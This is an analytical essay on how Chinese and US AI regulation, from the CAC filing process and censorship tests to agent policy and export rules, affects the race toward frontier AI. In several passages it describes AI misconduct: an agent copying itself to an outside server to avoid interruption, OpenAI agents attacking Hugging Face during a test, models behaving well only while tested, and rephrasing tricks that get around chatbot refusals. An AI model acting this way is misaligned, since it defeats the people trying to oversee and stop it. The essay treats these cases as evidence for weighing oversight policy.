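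China does seem to matter to Anthropic's decision not to stop altogether. Diario TI reports that Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not win the race. On that account, China gives Anthropic a reason to continue at all, in addition to the pressure from domestic rivals not to go too slowly.

Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had listed them only on November 19. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. One rise in a volatile new stock is weak evidence that shareholders don't always want a company to hurry. A delay long enough to reduce Anthropic's revenue would be a better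 test.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. His company, Anthropic, was willing to do so in November, but he describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it could also decide then that Google had got too far ahead for it to keep waiting.

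Some critics think Anthropic's strategy adds to the competitive pressure it complains about. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, sets out the objection that the company races toward superintelligence so that it can set a good example, and that this leads others to race too. In a reply quoted in the post, Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff may therefore encourage caution even where competition for customers discourages it. The blogger likes the idea but worries that some applicants may praise the practice mainly to get the job.

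### What outsiders can tell about Chinese developers

Chinese developers are harder to judge, partly because so few publish their safety work. A company might test its models carefully but keep the results private to avoid revealing weaknesses to rivals or raising dangers the Communist Party has not yet discussed. Publication doesn't guarantee care either. Anthropic, for example, published a clear pledge and later withdrew it.

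Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot could use it to test their systems, but only the companies' own records and staff could confirm whether they do.

Some of this secrecy matters less for open-weight models, because outsiders can test whether a model will help with a crime or resist instructions. But they can test it only after the developer has published it and can no longer take it back. They also can't see how a company uses its models internally, which is where OpenAI's trouble began in July. Silence about internal testing is therefore more worrying than silence about a chatbot's answers, though it isn't evidence of neglect.

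If Chinese developers do neglect such testing, American export controls may be partly responsible, even without a race to superintelligence. Alibaba, for example, is short of computing power and has many domestic rivals, so it may be reluctant to use much of what it has on long safety tests. Export controls add to the shortage, and could make Chinese developers less careful as well as slower. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that obtain more chips run more safety tests or just train larger models.

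## What China's mandatory controls on AI output require

Chinese developers publish little about their safety tests, but the government requires them to test whether their chatbots avoid forbidden subjects. A company has to satisfy regulators on this before it offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Whether these rules also help people keep control of advanced AI depends on which systems they cover and what developers have to test for.

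### The regulation and the filing

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies, and it took effect in August 2023.

Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or spreads false and harmful information. The article also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, which other countries commonly regulate too. Article 9 makes the company legally responsible for its model's output, as the producer of the content. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter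 to the authorities.

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that this phrase generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. An earlier draft would have required an assessment for every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

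China's filing requirement for algorithms began as paperwork. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms recommend videos or news have had to register them within ten working days of launch. In 2024, Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the filing process told Bit Wise that regulators had added a second, much harder filing for generative AI, with little public explanation.

For this second filing, the company submits its own test results, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for the workers who label training data. It also gives officials accounts so they can question the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. A company can't formally fail, but it can be stuck in this loop for a long time. The CAC doesn't publish its testers' questions. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed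 thought forbidden content was the main concern.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. By August 2024 the CAC had accepted 190 models, but it publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

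The process may have changed since then. One lawyer said the CAC couldn't keep up with the filings and was thinking of reserving the harder process for riskier models. But the main requirement seems to have survived. In November 2025, Beijing formalized rules requiring chatbots to pass an ideological test before going public, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

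### The standard behind the regulation

The Interim Measures are too vague for an engineer to know what to test. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. Standards of this type are formally recommendations, but according to Bit Wise, this one might become binding in practice because companies rely on it when they file.

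The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including pornography and promoting terrorism as well as political dissent. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offenses, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The list does not include the risk of a model disobeying its developers.

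Developers check for these risks in the training data and again in the finished model:

| What the developer checks | How much it checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% forbidden material |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
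| Answers to general test questions | At least 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The developer also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week. It only has to cover the first two groups of risks, the political and discriminatory ones. The developer updates the test questions every month, which Bit Wise explains as a way to keep up with changing censorship orders.

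The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China. A model must answer questions on topics including the country's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that the CAC also limits how many questions a model may decline in its tests. The government evidently wants chatbots to discuss China in an acceptable way.

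These figures are minimums, and regulators often want more. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, according to Bit Wise. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gives higher figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the party.

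The developers run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that hardly anyone does. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker who thinks companies may train on forbidden data and conceal it. Officials with a test account would catch a chatbot that gave forbidden answers, but they would have much more trouble finding out what data it was trained on.

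### What changed in the final version

The draft of May 2024, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), had the same 31 risks and the same main numbers. The final version is stricter in some respects. It moves the 90 percent pass mark for general answers from a reference appendix to the main text, though the 95 percent refusal rate is still in the appendix. Test questions must now cover every language the service supports. Services that run on a user's own device must have a keyword filter and keep safety logs.

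The drafters loosened or removed other requirements. The draft required every developer to have labeling rules for all 31 risks, but those rules are now optional. The drafters also removed a requirement to assess whether the supply of chips and software was secure.

The standard does not restore the warning about deception and self-copying that was dropped in 2024. In CSET's translation of the earlier technical document, that warning was a single sentence that also covered malware and biological and chemical weapons. It had no test attached, so removing it probably changed little in practice. But a developer can now meet every requirement of the standard without checking whether its model would deceive its operators.

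The new requirement most relevant to human control is a regular check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A model with a backdoor acts normally until it encounters the trigger. A model that was deceiving its developers might also act normally until it had an opportunity to misbehave, so techniques for finding backdoors could help detect deception. But people usually worry about backdoors that someone planted, and the standard doesn't require developers to look for harmful goals that nobody intended.

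### One forbidden question, from training to the public

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot in training what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and it correctly answers that soldiers killed protesters. The company developing the chatbot must make sure the public never gets that answer.

The developer already tried to keep forbidden material out when it collected the training data. It rejected any website where more than 5 percent of a sample was forbidden, and filtered what remained. But filters miss some material, and the rules allow up to 4 percent of the items checked by hand to be unacceptable. A model can also piece together an event from passing mentions, so this one still learned what happened.

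The company then trains the model on examples in which it declines such questions. This changes the model's responses but may not remove the facts it learned. The company tests the model on 300 questions that it must refuse. The model can answer up to 15 of them and still pass, so it could pass even if it answered the question about Tiananmen. But officials with a test account would very likely ask about Tiananmen themselves, and they could delay the release until the model refused.

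After the release, software checks each question for forbidden keywords before the model answers, and can block the question if it finds one. A user who avoids the obvious words may get past this check, but a second filter then examines the answer. A commenter on Bit Wise's explainer described watching DeepSeek begin to answer a sensitive question, then refuse and delete everything it had written. The company must also have staff who monitor the service, and must set limits after which it suspends users who keep entering forbidden material.

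Several of these controls are outside the model, which is sensible because they work even when the model's training has failed. Anthropic's classifiers are also outside the model, though they serve a very different purpose.

Controls outside the model are easy to lose, however. If the company publishes the model's weights, someone abroad can run it without the company's filters. Only the effects of training remain, and users can modify those too.

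### How well the censorship works, and what it costs

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. It reports that the chatbots either refused to answer or followed the official line, with almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused most often. Some answers dismissed documented facts as "baseless speculation".

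These tests used only a few prompts per topic, so they can't show how well the chatbots would hold up against a determined user. The reader who saw DeepSeek delete its answer also found that an indirect question could get a detailed reply on a topic the chatbot had refused to discuss when asked directly. A filter that works in several languages can stop users from evading it by switching languages, but there are far more ways to rephrase a question.

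The standard's tests don't require anyone to try to get around a model's refusals. Bit Wise gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks about Tiananmen, gets a refusal, and then asks for the "false narratives" that foreign media spread about it. A model could pass the tests and still answer the second request. Bit Wise adds that such simple tricks don't work on commercial Chinese chatbots, and that a refusal usually ends the conversation.

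The final version of the standard goes a little further than the draft Bit Wise examined. It suggests that developers collect questions that could provoke bad answers, train the model on them, and test it again. It requires them to monitor what users type for attempts to attack the model. But it doesn't require them to prove before release that skilled testers tried to trick the model and failed.

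In *AI in Chains*, Qi predicted in 2023 that censorship would make Chinese models worse because filtering would leave them with less varied training data. Chinese models have since come within months of the American frontier, so filtering can't have crippled them, although nobody knows how good they would be without it. The effect on coding and mathematics is probably small, because models learn those skills mostly from material that censors have no reason to remove.

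The harm to honesty is harder to dismiss. A chatbot that calls a documented massacre speculation misleads its users because its developers had to keep it to the official line. A model trained to mislead people about history might also become more likely to mislead its developers about its own work. Or it might learn to treat certain topics as exceptions and be honest about everything else. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of the same model identical training, except that only one gets the political part, and comparing how often each reports its mistakes on ordinary tasks.

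### Newer rules on labels, human-like services and agents

China has added several rules since the 2023 Interim Measures, which already required companies to label AI-generated images and video. Labeling measures in force since September 2025 require visible labels on several kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. Labels help people recognize fakes, but they don't affect whether a developer can stop a system.

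On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for services in which an AI interacts with users as if it were a person. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the rules took effect on July 15. They require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, and propose a "sandbox" platform for AI security. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom human-like agents in their chatbots before the rules took effect. Chinese regulators can evidently get large companies to withdraw a popular kind of product.

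Ethics rules issued in March 2026 may reach further, because they could cover research that never becomes a public service. According to Latham & Watkins, organizations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review the work. Some high-risk projects affecting people's behavior, emotions or health also need expert review. But the organization's own committee would do most reviews, and a committee concerned with users' emotions might offer little guidance on a model that resists being switched off.

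The policy on AI agents is the most relevant to human control because agents take actions as well as produce text. The CAC and two other agencies issued it on May 8, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a distinct subject of governance. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that the CAC named "unauthorized operation" and "behavioral malfunction" among the dangers. These terms could describe much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

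City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* says that users must have the final say over decisions and be able to see what an agent does. Agents in high-risk fields such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls. In low-risk fields, companies will regulate themselves. The government also plans to give agents digital identities so it can trace them.

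Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the document on AI agents as guidelines, and much of it sets out what the authorities intend to do, so "regulations" is too strong a word for it. The document also promotes agents, setting a goal of 70 percent adoption in major industries by 2027 and approving 19 uses, including scientific research.

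In November 2026, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among 20 organizations that issued a voluntary pact on agents, led by a government research institute. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, which include stronger defenses against hacking and better internal oversight, but also faster deployment in industry. None commits the organizations to test whether people can stop an agent that misbehaves.

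### Could output control become human control?

The best argument that China's controls could help govern the risks of frontier AI is that officials can already examine a chatbot before its public release and delay that release for as long as they like. Bit Wise suggests that such a licensing system might become a powerful tool for this purpose. The CAC could add tests for deception or self-copying to the ones it already runs, without needing new powers to inspect models.

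China also has staff and procedures that would help. Companies employ people to write test questions, monitor services and retrain models that give unacceptable answers, and they must reassess a model after an important update. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires them to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give technical help. An American company asked to do this for the first time would probably resist for months to protect its trade secrets.

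But some of the worst dangers can arise before a model is released, and Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore build a very capable model and use thousands of copies to design its successor without filing anything under these rules. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Hacking is illegal in China too, but a Chinese company running a similar test wouldn't have to show the CAC beforehand that its agents couldn't get out of the test environment.

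The tests also examine a model's words, so they can miss dangerous actions. An agent ordered to finish a long calculation might copy itself to an outside server so that nobody can interrupt it, all without producing a forbidden word. A keyword filter would not flag this, and an official chatting with the same model might get only polite replies. To catch the problem, testers would have to give the agent tools and a reason to misbehave, then watch what it did.

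Even the pass marks suit failures that a company can correct afterward. If a chatbot gives one forbidden answer in 20, the company is embarrassed, but it can delete the answers and retrain the chatbot. If a system escapes human control once, people might not get the chance to correct it. The warehouse robot that ignored its stop button twice in 10,000 trials would have had only about an 18 percent chance of showing the fault in 1,000 tests. Even if the fault had appeared, the robot would have scored at least 99 percent, well above the pass mark of 90.

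A model may also recognize that it is being tested. This matters less for censorship, because the filters keep working after release and can catch a chatbot that behaved well only while officials were testing it. The standard has no comparable safeguard for actions. It requires companies to monitor what goes into a model and what it writes, but not to limit what an agent can access or to prove that they can shut it down. The agent policy may eventually add some of these safeguards, at least in high-risk fields.

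Adding new tests to the filing process would be fairly easy in principle, but the CAC was already short of capacity when its testers were mostly asking models questions. It would need staff who could build realistic trials for agents, and enough time to run them. Extending the process to models that companies use only internally would be a bigger change. The government would have to remove the research exemption in Article 2, and inspectors would have to examine the systems that companies have the most reason to keep secret from their rivals.

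## How each country's rules change the incentive to race

A rule that makes companies wait before they release a model can slow a race, but a government that fears losing the race may weaken the rule or never adopt it. There is good evidence in both countries that this fear has weakened or blocked rules. Evidence that rules have slowed the race is harder to find, because most of the rules in force govern what a company offers the public and barely restrict what it builds.

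### When Beijing tightens and when it loosens

Singer and Sheehan think Beijing's AI policy follows a cycle. When China's leaders see the country as technologically weak, they look to technology for economic growth and give companies more freedom. When they see it as strong, they reassert control. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How China saw its own AI | Economy | Policy |
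|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Investigations and fines for technology companies, and rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, and a delay to a general AI law |
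| "Crossroads Era", since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Promotion of AI, along with labeling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek |

The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy in the first period, and the CAC had only a small role. Chinese startups received 11 percent of the world's investment in AI startups in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017. In the second period, Chinese companies dominated the global market for facial recognition, and many people in the party thought strict rules would do the industry little harm. The CAC became the main regulator and set up the algorithm register that it later adapted for chatbots.

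The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only four periods, and nobody has separately measured how confident Chinese leaders felt. The economic evidence fits less well than the technological evidence. Growth was healthy when rules were light, and the crackdown began in the year of the first pandemic lockdowns. Officials may also have written few rules in 2017 because the products were new.

### How the 2023 draft changed

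The regulation on generative AI is the best evidence for the cycle. The CAC published a draft on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The public had until May 10 to comment (Sun and Zeng, 2023, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*). The final version, the Interim Measures, came out on July 13.

The table compares the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), with the final version. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to interrupt AI systems, reproduces the final articles on corrections and penalties.

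| Subject | April draft | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public, with an exemption for developers that don't offer any |
| Training data | Developers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
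| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension, with no fine |

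The draft may have been narrower than the first row suggests, because its Chinese wording could also mean that it covered only people who develop or use AI to serve the public.

China's draft rule on training data would have set its AI companies back by months, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Early Chinese models often built on open models such as Meta's Llama, the article explains, and those had learned from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain material that China censors. The article also says the draft required training data to reflect "core socialist values". The draft actually applied that phrase to output, but its demand for lawful and accurate data could have had much the same effect, since no developer could have guaranteed that everything in a vast collection of web pages was true.

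Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published suggestions for softening it. Baidu, which had released its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, signed the final version second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures on a Chinese regulation shows influence. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

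Fear of falling behind can't fully explain this episode. China already felt behind in April, so if the cycle were the whole explanation, the draft would have been lenient. Singer and Sheehan say officials began with their usual approach and then met unprecedented pushback. Officials would have had to change the impossible requirements even if OpenAI had never existed. But they also narrowed the filing requirement, which companies could have met in its broader form. That looks more like an effort to help the industry, though youth unemployment above 20 percent gave officials reason to do so even without a foreign rival.

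Most of what officials gave up had little to do with human control. Neither version required developers to test whether they could stop a model. The research exemption matters more because it covers models that companies use only internally. If competition with the United States helped produce that exemption, the exemption may be the competition's most important effect on Chinese regulation. Officials later regained some control over training data through the technical standard that limits how much forbidden material the data may contain.

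### What has happened since DeepSeek

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 should have encouraged Beijing to tighten its rules, but the weak economy gave it a reason not to. Investment in Chinese AI startups in the first quarter of that year was down nearly half from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan didn't predict which of the two would influence Beijing more.

Beijing has tightened AI regulation in several respects. In December 2025, officials proposed rules for human-like chatbots that again called for training only on government-approved information, according to The Star. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports stricter enforcement, driven by the labeling requirements and new industry-specific rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps the CAC penalized over labels.

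Yet the State Council dropped a draft general AI law from its 2025 legislative plan (Geopolitechs, 2025), and China still had no such law as of October 2026 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). On November 26, 2026, the National Data Administration published a draft policy to encourage the use of data for AI (Kangxin, *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集*, 2026).

The CAC is also accepting far more services. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that the register grew by 133 in September and October 2026, to 1,245. Singer and Sheehan offer an explanation unrelated to the race. Officials may have decided that chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

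The strongest sign of a new desire for control is a draft rule on exports. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring a license before a company sends the core technology of a leading AI model abroad, including its weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would qualify if it met any of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
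2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or number of uses.

As of October 20, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition, and four met the second. The draft rule is meant to restrain releases, but it could speed them up until it becomes final. It wouldn't cover technology that is already public, so companies have a reason to publish their largest models before then.

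These events fit the cycle only loosely. A confident government would be more likely to treat its models as secrets, but a new product or an accident can also prompt new rules. In March 2025, three students died in the crash of a Xiaomi car that was using assisted driving. Regulators then slowed approvals of self-driving systems, even though carmakers had already begun preparing for mass production.

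### What the rules cost Chinese developers

When Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it told investors that at least six sets of AI rules were a heavy burden to follow, according to The Star. It said it couldn't be sure regulators would always find it compliant, and that a failure could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". The warning shows that the rules are a real concern, but companies selling shares have a strong incentive to list anything that might go wrong. It also doesn't include an estimate of how many months or engineers compliance takes.

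Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on August 31, 2023, about five months after invited users got it and 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. The rules probably caused some of that wait and ordinary improvements the rest, so five months is a rough upper limit on how long the rules delayed this early product. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, thinks published requirements can speed up a release, because a company that knows what officials want can prepare in advance.

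Developers also face burdens from outside the CAC. In September 2026 China's highest court issued guidance on AI disputes. Legal 500's *China's New AI Dispute Rules* (2026) explains that a developer that denies infringing someone's rights must show the court where its training data came from and how it trained the model. Developers therefore have to keep records for years in case they are sued. The court wants these records for resolving disputes, but they could also help an investigator find out why a model misbehaved.

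Chinese developers' progress since 2024 suggests that the Communist Party's controls have not held China back as badly as it was reasonable to expect then. That year, The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* argued that these controls, including censorship and limits on sending data abroad, were the biggest obstacle to the party's success in AI. It called the party's obsession with security a straitjacket.

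The shortage of chips better explains the remaining gap. According to The Star, access to chips has been the Chinese industry's main concern. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold in the new export rule. The Interim Measures also don't apply to research or to services offered only abroad. If the measures were the main obstacle, Chinese companies should be doing much better in those areas than with chatbots at home, but there is little sign of this.

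### What American developers have to do

The US government has few binding safety rules for frontier models, but in June 2026 it intervened in their release three times, as Hogue-Spears recounts. On June 2 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system in which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before release. The order also called for a classified test of hacking ability, but it did not authorize anyone to require a license.

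Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models worldwide. The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it widely on July 9 after more testing. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

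The US government can therefore delay a release without a law that clearly authorizes it to. But a company can't easily plan for a request that officials might not make, and a rival can't tell whether the next model will face the same request.

In the United States, binding safety duties come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to plan for the possibility that a system could escape human control or kill many people. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News. SB 53 addresses loss of control more directly than anything in China's filing process. Scott Singer told The Star that OpenAI and Alibaba have quite different legal duties to test models before release, and that China's rules focus more on information and data.

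On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory that found the audits too slow could leave, just as Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

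### "China will win"

The race has also made it harder to pass new rules in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. Congress didn't enact the ban, but House Speaker Mike Johnson later made a similar argument. He said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves, according to a September 2026 Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

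In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't do so unless China does, and China won't. He notes that many people who rely on this argument admit they know little about China. The premise that China won't slow down is less certain than it sounds. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written with Matt Sheehan, Zhuang (2026) found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles were skeptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it.

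People who say "China will win" often treat a short delay as if it were a halt. Even if their whole argument were right, it would only be a reason for America not to stop alone. America could still require companies to publish safety plans and report dangerous test results, since Alexander estimates the delay from such rules at days.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks its supporters' promise of security depends on three assumptions, and that all three are wrong.

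The first is that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country would give up its protections for an advantage that soon disappears. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an ordinary lead to last for years, but it is less convincing against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a country could win for good during an intelligence explosion even with a short lead. A 2 percent gap in scores also doesn't show how many months behind a country is, or whether it could keep up without copying.

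Abiri also disputes the assumption that rules slow innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. But both companies had many other advantages, and rich countries have more rules, so their wealth may be what attracts investment. A research review he cites offers better support, finding that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. However, carmakers usually had years to adapt, while AI developers worry about losing months.

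Finally, he disputes the assumption that moving faster makes a country safer overall. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build after that. In the long term, he thinks countries would deploy AGI they can't control. This is the strongest part of his case. An American model that helps a terrorist, or escapes its developer, can hurt Americans however far behind China is. This doesn't show that every rule makes a country safer, and American rules do nothing about an uncontrolled Chinese system. But anyone who wants to drop a rule for national security has to consider the danger from American systems too.

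People in China make the same argument for speed. Zhang's title about failing to develop makes a point that an American lobbyist could make about the United States. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told The Star that China doesn't want strict laws to harm companies' incentives to innovate. Each country can cite the other's progress as a reason to require less of its own developers.

### Who can stop a company, and who pays

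The two systems create different incentives even when they deal with the same kind of model.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | The CAC, by withholding acceptance or ordering a company to suspend a service | The Commerce Department, through export controls, but no agency licenses models |
| What the rules cover | Mainly services for the public in mainland China | Mainly large developers' safety plans and reports, with voluntary federal testing |
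| Who bears the cost of delay | Every company that has to file | Often only the company that agrees to wait or receives an order |
| What a foreign rival can see | Accepted filings and a chatbot's answers | Published safety plans, but not classified test results |

A delay hurts a company less when its competitors have to wait too. Alibaba and Moonshot face the same filing process, so it gives neither much advantage over the other. Chinese regulation and censorship have also long protected domestic technology companies from their main Western competitors, so a foreign chatbot is less likely to take Alibaba's customers while Alibaba waits. By contrast, when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, Google could still sell to the same customers.

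Whether a rule covers training or only release matters even more. Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model in June and the CAC accepts it in September. The company loses three months of sales to the mainland public. Meanwhile, its engineers can use the model to write software for the next one, which they may finish on schedule. A rule that required approval before a very large training run would delay the next model as well, but it would also give the company a strong reason to hide the run or split it into smaller ones.

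Neither country's rules do much to reassure the other. American officials can question a Chinese chatbot but can't examine the agents its developer uses internally, while Chinese officials can read an American company's safety plan but can't easily tell whether the company follows it. Rules may still prevent accidents when rivals can't verify compliance, but they do little to persuade those rivals to slow down.

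### Do output controls slow the race?

China's output controls slow the release of chatbots, since companies must first spend time and money complying, but there is little evidence that they slow the development of more capable models. Research is exempt, the CAC accepts services at a growing rate, and Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap with American ones.

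The controls do have some effect on the race. They take up the time of engineers and regulators who could otherwise have worked on keeping agents under control. They also give a company a reason to put its most sensitive work into research or products for foreigners, which the rules don't cover.

The claim that China's rules would make it easier to slow AI development later has more support. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that the country's measures mostly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, but calls them important precedents. Under an extension Hogue-Spears describes, companies would add their models' hacking ability and capacity to act alone to the existing filing, and would face new checks after retraining a model or giving it new tools. Officials could also set conditions on who may use the model. Nonbinding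 guidance from September 2025 already lists loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers that people can operate.

Hogue-Spears sees little evidence that Beijing would use this machinery to halt development. He expects it to speed development up inside a protected circle while limiting which outsiders get the results. The draft export rule fits that expectation. It could keep a dangerous model's weights from spreading, but it would also prevent foreign researchers from testing the model themselves.

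If Beijing tightens control when it feels strong, it is least likely to stop its developers when it thinks they are losing. An American strategy of keeping China well behind might therefore make Beijing less cautious, which would make an American pause riskier. The effect could be small, since Chinese leaders might fear an uncontrolled system enough to restrain their developers even while behind. China's softening of a censorship rule in 2023 is weak evidence of how they would respond to that danger.

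## What Chinese leaders have said and done

Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, called for AI to stay under human control at least three times in 2026: in Shanghai in July, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. If he fears that humans could lose control of AI, China's leaders might restrain the country's developers even while they believe it is behind the United States. But Chinese officials also talk about control when they are worried about foreign suppliers, political rumors or autonomous weapons.

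### Does Xi think AI could escape?

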